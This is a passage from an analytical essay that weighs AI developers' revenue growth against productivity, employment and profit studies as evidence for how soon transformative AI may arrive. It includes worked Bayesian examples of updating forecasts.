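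Leaving out a few such tasks can hide a large gain. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 20, or by 47%. If the developer withholds the long task, the trial would show no gain. Only a minority of developers left out tasks, which limits the error, but METR considers the trial very weak evidence about the size of the speedup. METR also had trouble measuring time, since some developers worked on something else while an agent ran.

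### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to check and add to the product. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

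Not all of that increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and removed changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compare AI users only with colleagues who had not yet started, gave average effects since adoption of about 1.14x and 1.18x, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. They think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

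The evidence suggests that engineers mostly did not split their work into smaller pieces, even though a public target gives them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The researchers could not measure how much the additional code was worth.

The gain also depended on the age of the code. AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. METR's first trial, which found a slowdown, also took place in mature projects. Much of the world's important software is old, so results from new projects may overstate what AI can do for a typical firm.

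Reviewing code became harder as the volume grew. Pull requests across the company roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, which doubled each reviewer's load. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers covered about 84% of pull requests by the end. The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, so quality did not collapse, but that measure would miss slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain.

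Spending grew much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, about 20-fold, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. The company also stopped using Cursor during this period, so its total AI spending rose somewhat less than 20-fold. The spending may still have been worthwhile. AI raised output by perhaps 46%, and $856 is only 7% of an engineer's monthly cost if that cost is $12,000.

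This matters for the revenue argument because a customer that starts out paying very little can increase its spending many times over for a moderate gain. It can't do so indefinitely, because another 20-fold increase would cost the company about $17,000 a month per developer, which it would pay only if AI did far more than raise output by half.

### From code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many current developers who appear not to use AI may use it privately. The table gives the combined effect of tools that complete code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work unattended.

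| Measure of output | After adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3x |

AI appears to have improved programming productivity by 30% when output is measured in releases, but by far more when it is measured in lines of code. Figures based on the amount of code written, such as Anthropic's 45-fold increase in code per engineer, exaggerate the improvement the most.

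The study was not randomized, and its estimate for pull requests is much higher than He and colleagues' 1.46x. People may also have adopted AI just as they were starting an ambitious project. Similar tests on coding tools without AI were meant to detect this timing effect, which would not easily explain why the gain shrinks at each later stage.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a weak-link model. A release needs both code and human work, such as review and testing, and having more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. A value of zero means they can't replace each other at all, and the researchers estimate 0.25. In a simplified version of the model with only one stage:

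Output = (a × C^(−3) + (1 − a) × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

Here C is the amount of code, H is human work, and a is the importance of code. C and H both start at 1. An elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of 1 − 1/0.25 = −3.

If code and human work have equal weight (a = 0.5), doubling the code raises output by 21%. Multiplying the code by 2.8 raises it by 24%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%. If human work has a weight of only a tenth, unlimited code raises output 2.2-fold. Doubling both inputs always doubles output. In this model, improving a code-writing tool soon adds little output, and further gains have to come from AI that can do the human part.

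Demirer and colleagues also tracked the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and SourceForge, a site for downloading programs. The number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased at any of the four. A growing share of new apps had almost no users, perhaps because the apps are poor or because people need time to discover them. The figures leave out programs that companies write for their own use, and coding agents have probably greatly increased the number of these.

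### Company profits

Every year, McKinsey asks people whether AI has affected their organization's operating profit (earnings before interest and taxes, or EBIT). *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 1,719 people surveyed in May and June 2026. Only 37% said AI had contributed anything to operating profit. The previous year's figure was 39% (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025), and a difference that small could easily be chance. Over the same period, the share of organizations expanding AI across the whole business rose from 38% to 44%.

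Answers to the question show whether there was any effect, but not whether it grew. A company whose gain rose from 1% of profit to 4% would count the same both times. But the share of respondents who attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its value significant also stayed at about 6%, so not many firms can have made large new gains.

Four fifths of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. METR's first trial is a reason to doubt some of those reports, but even real gains may not raise their employers' profits. An accountant who finishes a report an hour early may spend the hour on something less valuable, and a firm whose rivals use the same tools may have to pass its savings on to customers.

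Managers have also overestimated how soon AI would reduce their workforce. In 2025, 32% expected cuts within a year, but Tinkoff and colleagues found that only 14% saw them. The share who expect cuts over the next year has still risen to 39%.

MIT's NANDA project gave a much more pessimistic figure in *The GenAI Divide* (2025), claiming that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. Its evidence was 52 interviews, 153 survey responses from business leaders and a review of about 300 publicly announced projects. The report found that 60% of organizations had considered an AI tool built for a particular business, 20% had tried one out and 5% had put one into use successfully. On those figures, a quarter of the organizations that ran a trial succeeded, so the 95% is not the failure rate for trials. The sample was small and not random, and the researchers observed it for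 only a few months. It can show that many early projects stalled, but it can't support a precise failure rate for the economy and is weak evidence about tools released since.

### Pay and employment

If AI made workers much more productive, it might change their pay, their hours or the number of people their employers need. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, tested this in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations that AI is likely to affect first, including software developers, accountants and teachers. They then linked the answers to government records of pay and hours.

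Two years after ChatGPT's launch, chatbots had not detectably changed the earnings or hours of workers who used them, compared with similar workers who did not. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result holds even for daily users, and for workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and provided training. Yet 19% of workers in the most supportive workplaces said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users spent the saved time on other tasks, so their recorded hours would not have fallen.

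Humlum and Vestergaard did not measure output, because their company accounts end in 2022. Pay may not reflect output, since an employee can produce more without getting a raise. Their pay and employment records also stop in December 2024, before coding agents spread. The study is good evidence that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 did not drastically change these jobs, but it does not cover the tools behind most of the revenue growth since then.

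American payroll records are more recent and show a change for young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, a payroll company, up to June 2026. Since November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and risen by about 10% in less exposed ones. The first group was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the second (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable gap, and there were no widespread job losses across the economy.

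Google economists instead blamed the gap on interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). But the gap kept growing long after rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for exposure to interest rates and remote work or leave out technology firms. It is also concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them, which interest rates would not explain.

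Other results make AI a less certain explanation. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, some of the differences between groups began before generative AI was widely used, and national surveys show a smaller gap. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline for young workers in Denmark, but it was no greater at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This is evidence against AI as the cause up to 2024, but it does not settle the question for later years, when the American gap grew further. Firms might also stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to do the work soon, in which case employment would change before productivity does.

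### National productivity

US labour productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates are erratic, and the previous quarter's rate was 2.1%. Third-quarter productivity was also 2.1% higher than a year earlier. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) gives revised growth of 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025. Productivity growth has therefore slowed a little during the two years in which AI revenue grew fastest.

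Productivity growth has still averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far and that the recent improvement probably has causes that predate generative AI. They did most of their analysis in June 2026.

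A rough calculation shows why the effect would be hard to see. The share of American work hours that AI assists rose by 2.2 percentage points in a little under two years. If each assisted hour produced a quarter more, that increase would have raised national output by about 0.55%, or 0.3 percentage points a year. If the gain shrank as much before reaching final output as it did on GitHub, where commits rose 180% but releases rose 30%, only 0.05 points a year would remain. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a similar forecast by Acemoglu, under 0.07 points a year over ten years, though it uses a slightly different measure of productivity. No one could detect a change of 0.3 or 0.05 points in a series that moves from 2.1% to 3.6% between quarters. But the calculation leaves out agents that work unattended.

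Productivity statistics also provide a check on Greenblatt's assumption that each dollar of AI revenue corresponds to $10 of GDP. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose by nearly $90 billion between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. If half of that came from the United States, a multiplier of 10 would mean that AI added about $440 billion to American output, or 1.5% of a $30 trillion economy. All other causes would then account for only about 0.6 percentage points of the year's productivity growth, compared with average growth of 1.5% a year in the decade before generative AI. If the American share of revenue was 72% for both companies, as it is for Anthropic, AI would account for all of the year's growth.

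The more likely explanation is that the multiplier is well below 10 at present, though underlying growth could instead have collapsed just as AI took over. With a multiplier of 3, AI would account for 0.4 to 0.6 points of the year's growth. That could fit the statistics, but it is still more than the Federal Reserve economists' description suggests. A lower multiplier also makes Greenblatt's date later.

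### Four explanations for the gap

Each of these explanations would account for heavy spending with little effect on measured productivity, but they have different implications for what should happen next and for timelines.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Implication for timelines |
|---|---|---|
| AI's gains are small | Careful trials keep finding small effects as models improve | Longer, because revenue overstates ability |
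| Firms need time and investment | Firms that reorganized early pull ahead, even with the same models | Longer for economic effects, unclear for AI's abilities |
| Slow steps limit output | Gains shrink at later steps, then jump when AI takes over a slow one | Depends on when AI can do the slow steps |
| Statistics miss the gains | Benefits appear in places that official figures do not cover | Shorter, because AI already does more than it seems |

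The first explanation fits the early evidence best. But for the ten developers who took part in both METR trials, the central estimate moved from a clear slowdown to an 18% time saving, and He and colleagues found one of the largest gains yet measured at a company. The gains for coding in new projects can therefore no longer be described as small. Gains may still be small in much other office work, where there are few recent trials.

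The second explanation is the productivity J-curve. When a new technology arrives, firms spend staff time on training, rewriting procedures and organizing data. This work creates lasting value, but official statistics mostly count the hours and not the result. Measured productivity therefore dips at first and rises later, like the letter J.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who produce 100 units a day, and it assigns five of them to reorganize the business around AI for a year. Output falls to 95, so measured productivity drops by 5%. When the work is finished, the same 100 employees produce 110 units. Measured productivity then rises by 16%, from 95 to 110, although the reorganization raised productivity by only 10% from its original level.

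Some of the evidence fits this. At the company He and colleagues studied, most of the gain came as developers accumulated experience with AI, and only a little came when they first started. The effect was 1.5x after three months and 2x after nine, though models also improved in that time and the researchers could not separate the two causes. In McKinsey's survey, nearly three quarters of the most successful firms had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others, but that could also be because successful firms can more easily pay for a redesign.

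The J-curve also predicts that more firms should report large profits from AI each year as their investments mature, but so far the share has not changed. A deep dip would also imply that national productivity growth had fallen below its earlier average, and it has not. A defender can always answer that the gains will come later, so the explanation needs a deadline. If firms that reorganized in 2024 and 2025 are no more productive than their rivals by 2028, the J-curve will be a much less plausible explanation.

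The third explanation has the most direct support, since Demirer and colleagues observed the gains shrinking from one stage to the next, and He and colleagues saw reviewers struggle to keep up. It is also the most relevant to short timelines, because AI research has slow steps too. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, but choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results take as long as before, research overall becomes only 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, times as fast. A forecast based on coding uplift could therefore put the acceleration of AI research too early.

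But if slow steps are the problem, progress could be sudden. If AI later did the other half of the work ten times as fast too, the total speedup would go from 1.8x to 10x. The software company has already handed much of its review to AI within about a year. Past productivity figures would show little sign of such a jump coming, so they are weak evidence against it.

The fourth explanation is certainly partly true. Official output excludes most of the value that people get from free chatbots, but that value is too small to explain much of the gap. Adding the whole $67 billion increase in American consumer surplus to GDP would raise the year's growth by only about 0.2 percentage points.

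Statistics may also miss software that companies write for themselves. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organization had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. A firm that does this still gets the software, but no software company records a sale. But gaps in national statistics can't explain why most firms see no effect in their own profits. Competition might explain that, if firms pass the benefit to customers as lower prices, but official statistics are designed to count lower prices as higher real output.

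### AI that could replace whole jobs

Proponents of short timelines can give the same reply here as to slow adoption, that firms would hardly need to reorganize for an AI that could take over a whole job. Such an AI could review code as well as write it, so the weak links would disappear too. On this view, the modest gains so far are little guide to what will happen when such an AI arrives, because they come from AI that can do only part of a job.

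The reply is sound within limits, but it assumes the arrival of AI that can replace whole jobs, which is the point in dispute. A proponent who dismisses present productivity as weak evidence about such AI can't rely on present revenue either, since nearly all of it comes from AI that does parts of jobs.

The revenue extrapolations also require very large sales before such an AI exists. At 3x a year, OpenAI and Anthropic would have a combined run rate of $1.2 trillion by late 2028. Unless AI could replace whole jobs by then, customers would have to pay that sum for tools that people still had to direct and check. If businesses are slow to reorganize around those tools, that could hold back the revenue growth that is supposed to show that AI will soon be able to replace workers.

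Even if AI could completely replace a remote worker, firms would still take time to adopt it. They would have to decide which systems it could access and who would be responsible for its mistakes, much as they do for new employees, and they would probably try it in a few roles first. Limits outside the firm, such as customer demand, would also remain. A firm that replaced all its programmers with AI would still need customers for its software. Developers have already used AI to publish many more apps, but people have not spent more time using new ones.

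## Deciding how far the evidence should move a timeline estimate

Nobody can read the probability of transformative AI directly off a revenue record. A forecaster has to ask how likely the record would be if transformative AI were near, and how likely it would be if it were not. The likelihood ratio compares the two answers:

Likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if transformative AI is near / probability of the evidence if it is not

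The odds someone should give after seeing the evidence are their earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. For example, a person who starts at 20% has odds of 1 to 4. Evidence with a ratio of 2 raises those to 2 to 4, a probability of 33%. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, even if it is surprising.

Revenue growth in 2026 surprised almost everyone, including people who expected powerful AI soon. Anthropic had predicted such AI by early 2027, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* considered about 6% likely. Yet Anthropic's plan for 2026 projected revenue of at most $18 billion, a third of what it will probably earn. Companies often give investors cautious forecasts, but if even Anthropic did not expect this growth, a forecaster should not now claim that short timelines made it almost certain.

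### A worked example

The example uses three hypotheses, and all its probabilities are illustrative:

- Transformative AI soon: it arrives within five years.
- Large ordinary technology: AI becomes one of the world's biggest industries but does not transform the economy within five years.
- Short boom: revenue soon levels off.

Suppose a forecaster gives these hypotheses 20%, 50% and 30% in August 2025. Over the next year, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate grows almost sixfold, from about $18 billion to $105 billion. She estimates how likely such growth was under each hypothesis, multiplies each estimate by that hypothesis's starting probability, and divides the results by their total so that they add up to 100%. She then does the same for the slowdown in late 2026, when combined quarterly growth fell from 75% to 48% and OpenAI's run rate stayed flat for two months.

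| | Transformative AI soon | Large ordinary technology | Short boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in August 2025 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Chance of the growth to August 2026 | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Product (total 15%) | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| Probability in August 2026 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Chance of the slowdown | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Product (total 64%) | 20% | 28% | 16% |
| Probability at the end of November 2026 | 31% | 44% | 25% |

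The growth has a likelihood ratio of 2.7 and the slowdown has a ratio of 0.7, so together they multiply the odds by 1.8. The probability of such growth in a short boom is set at 10% because a boom also has a very fast year before it ends.

The slowdown moves the forecaster's estimate less than the growth did because several explanations for it fit all three hypotheses. In Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO*, investor Jung In Yun warned that further price cuts could hold back revenue even if usage grew strongly. That could happen whether or not transformative AI is near. But price cuts had not yet done much harm at Anthropic. In *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company's adjusted operating margin fell only from 19% to 15%, largely because of expensive short-term computing power.

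Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumption changed | Start | After the growth | After the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 40% | 31% |
| Sceptical start (5%, 60%, 35%) | 5% | 12% | 9% |
| Confident start (50%, 30%, 20%) | 50% | 73% | 65% |
| A large ordinary technology had a 30% chance of such growth | 20% | 25% | 19% |
| Both other hypotheses gave such growth only a 3% chance | 20% | 71% | 63% |
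| If transformative AI is near, the slowdown had only a 20% chance | 20% | 40% | 15% |

Two people who agree about the evidence can end at 9% and 65% because their starting probabilities were far apart. People who start with the same probability disagree mainly about how often an ordinary technology would grow like this. No earlier company tripled its revenue from a base above $10 billion, which suggests a low figure. But AI companies can sell a new product through cloud services that most large firms already use, and since earlier companies lacked that advantage, the figure may be higher than their record suggests.

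Forecasters should write these estimates down before seeing the result, because it is easy to adjust them afterward. In a post, Redwood Research tried to do this for Anthropic's prediction by describing what would have to happen in the years up to 2027 for it to come true. Redwood gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished the company had also predicted intermediate steps that people could check earlier.

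Errors in the figures weaken any update. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) describes a correction that removed much of an apparent acceleration within days. Suppose a real acceleration has a 30% chance if transformative AI is near and a 12% chance if AI is a large but ordinary technology. Suppose also that when there is no acceleration, the press wrongly reports one 10% of the time. The chance of reading such a report is then 37% in the first case and 21% in the second, and the likelihood ratio drops from 2.5 to 1.8.

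A slowdown can also leave a forecaster less certain. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow its range of dates. The project replied that the range should narrow on average, but that data pointing to later dates might widen it by spreading the probability over more years.

### Evidence with shared causes

Proponents often cite revenue, benchmark scores, time horizons and investment together, but these are not independent pieces of evidence. A better model scores higher on benchmarks, completes longer tasks, attracts customers and encourages investors. Revenue and investment in turn pay for the compute that makes the next model better. The likelihood ratios therefore can't simply be multiplied. If each were 2, multiplying them would give 16, enough to take someone from 20% to 80%.

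To avoid double counting, a forecaster has to count only the evidence that each trend adds to the others. After seeing benchmark scores rise, she should ask how much more likely the revenue growth is, given those scores, if transformative AI is near than if it is not. If the first trend has a ratio of 2 and each of the other three adds only 1.2, the combined ratio is about 3.5, and the probability rises from 20% to 46%.

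Revenue adds the most to the evidence from a high benchmark score when the doubt about that score is that the developer may have trained its model for the test. It adds little when the doubt applies to revenue as well, such as whether a model that does well on short, supervised tasks could run a project for months.

Sceptics can double count evidence too. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI missed its revenue outlook, reduced its latest funding round and lowered its target valuation. These three warnings probably overlap, because investors had likely noticed the weak sales, and one poorly received model may explain much of all three.

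A model that assumes fast growth in compute spending already includes the progress that revenue pays for, so a forecaster who uses one should not add that progress again.

### How much weight forecasters give revenue

You and Bye think that each further year, or even quarter, of such growth is important evidence about where AI is heading. Each year without a slowdown could suggest that AI will not follow the path of earlier industries, but they acknowledge that coding agents may have caused only a temporary spurt in growth.

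The next year or two of growth would fit a large ordinary technology almost as well as transformative AI. You and Bye themselves expect that if benchmark scores keep rising and combined revenue passes $300 billion in the next year, AI will eventually be a trillion-dollar industry even if progress then stops. Another tripling would be strong evidence against a short boom but much weaker evidence for transformative AI. Growth from $1.2 trillion to $3.5 trillion would better distinguish the two possibilities, but at 3x a year that would not happen until 2029. By then, anyone who needed to prepare for transformative AI around 2031 would have little time left.

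Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt take short timelines seriously but give revenue less weight. In a 2025 exchange, Lifland called revenue extrapolation a useful exercise that provides much less evidence than his group's model of AI progress, which did not yet use revenue. He argued that start-ups' growth usually slows as they get bigger, and that nobody can say how far AI will depart from that pattern without first predicting what the models will be able to do. Greenblatt agreed that revenue probably doesn't address the main point of dispute, but said it makes drastic change within four years at least plausible.

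One participant in that exchange answered that revenue is itself evidence about what the models can do. Most companies do not keep dramatically improving their products after their first success, so very fast growth that lasts for years suggests that AI developers do. The participant allowed that the growth could instead come from diffusion, if present models can earn more than people realize.

Revenue from coding alone might be more relevant to the dispute. In the discussion of *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), a reply suggested that revenue might be useful evidence if AI for coding seemed about to earn more than all software engineers combined. Engineers earn roughly $1.2 trillion a year, about nine times the two developers' present run rate from all uses. Coding revenue above that level would be hard to explain unless AI did much of the engineers' work. Revenue below it would be weaker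 evidence that AI was not doing that work, since competition could make AI's work very cheap.

Yarrow Bouchard, the sceptic who replied to Schubert, illustrated the demand for a causal explanation by noting that a car will not eventually exceed the speed of light just because it is accelerating. Bouchard also extrapolated the sales of Jersey Mike's, a sandwich chain that grew from $2.68 billion in 2022 to $4.2 billion in 2025, until they exceeded US GDP. That would take about 60 years at the chain's actual growth rate, not the 30 that Bouchard gave, but either way nobody would take the extrapolation as evidence that the chain was about to invent AGI.

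Bouchard was also willing to bet that Anthropic's run rate would not reach $125 billion by the end of 2026, the level its three-year trend implied. At October's growth rate it would end the year at about $105 billion, so Bouchard will probably be right. If the three-year trend continued, Anthropic's revenue would reach $9 trillion a year in 2029. Bouchard calculates that this would make the company worth $4.6 trillion today even on very conservative assumptions, far more than the $1.5 trillion valuation that Sacra lists. But even the lower valuation is consistent with investors giving that path as much as a one-in-three chance.

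Proponents do have a causal account, a loop in which better models bring in the revenue that pays for still better ones. A sandwich chain has no such loop, and it can sell more sandwiches without making a better product. The account also makes testable predictions, since sales should rise after a much better model and stall after a disappointing one, as OpenAI's roughly did in autumn 2026. But it cannot establish that models will keep improving for another five or six years.

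Requiring an explanation is also too strict for short forecasts. FutureSearch's plain exponential curve had no causal model, yet it came within 10% of OpenAI's run rate 19 months later. People who expect AI revenue to slow because other companies' revenue did are also relying on a statistical pattern.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a causal reason to expect slow change. They call AI a normal technology, meaning that it will transform society much as electricity, the car and the internet did. As O'Reilly summarizes their argument, the pace of adoption matters more than the pace of invention, and economic, social and infrastructure constraints limit adoption. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold over decades. On this view, AI developers' revenue shows how fast the customers most ready to adopt it, such as software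 engineers, did so, and most other industries will be slower. AI's small effect on national productivity so far fits this view well.

It is harder to say what evidence would count against them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that the core of their thesis is a framework for how AI and society affect each other, not any specific impact, and they consider it a very weak claim. Revenue can't be evidence for or against a framework that fits any revenue path. It could count against their prediction that AI will take decades to spread. If the two developers were earning $3.5 trillion a year by late 2029, AI would have spread much faster than that prediction suggests. Slow adoption by customers is a weaker argument against the scenarios of sudden acceleration that they also reject, because a developer can use a new model in its own research without waiting for other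 firms to reorganize.

### Whether AI could become powerful before revenue shows it

A developer could have an AI able to transform the economy before any such change appears in the economy, and while the developer's own sales still look ordinary. Anthropic already uses most of its computing power for its own work rather than for serving customers.

AI developers appear to be automating more of their own work. Epoch AI studied 41 main contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked AI models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of days with contributions represented more than 24 hours of such work, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

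Coding is only part of AI research, but AI may be improving at other parts too. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers that test research taste, the judgement of which ideas are worth pursuing. But Anthropic is still far from doing without people. Financial Express reports that its staff grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, to roughly 5,300.

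Revenue might give little advance warning of an automated coder, as a rough calculation shows. Daniel Kokotajlo's simple uplift model puts the automated coder in about May 2028. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate would be about $710 billion if it triples every year, or about $330 billion if it doubles in the first year and grows 1.5x in the next. Both figures are less than 1% of the present world economy, so someone waiting for trillions in revenue would get no warning. The developers would still need enough money from customers or investors to pay for compute, so this path would be much less likely if both sources collapsed.

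Modest revenue is therefore only moderate evidence against short timelines. In the worked example, slower growth would have lowered the probability of transformative AI soon from 20% to 16%, while the fast growth to August 2026 raised it to 40% under the same assumptions. Someone who would have stayed at 20% after slow growth, reasoning that developers were keeping their best models for themselves, should also have stayed at 20% after fast growth.
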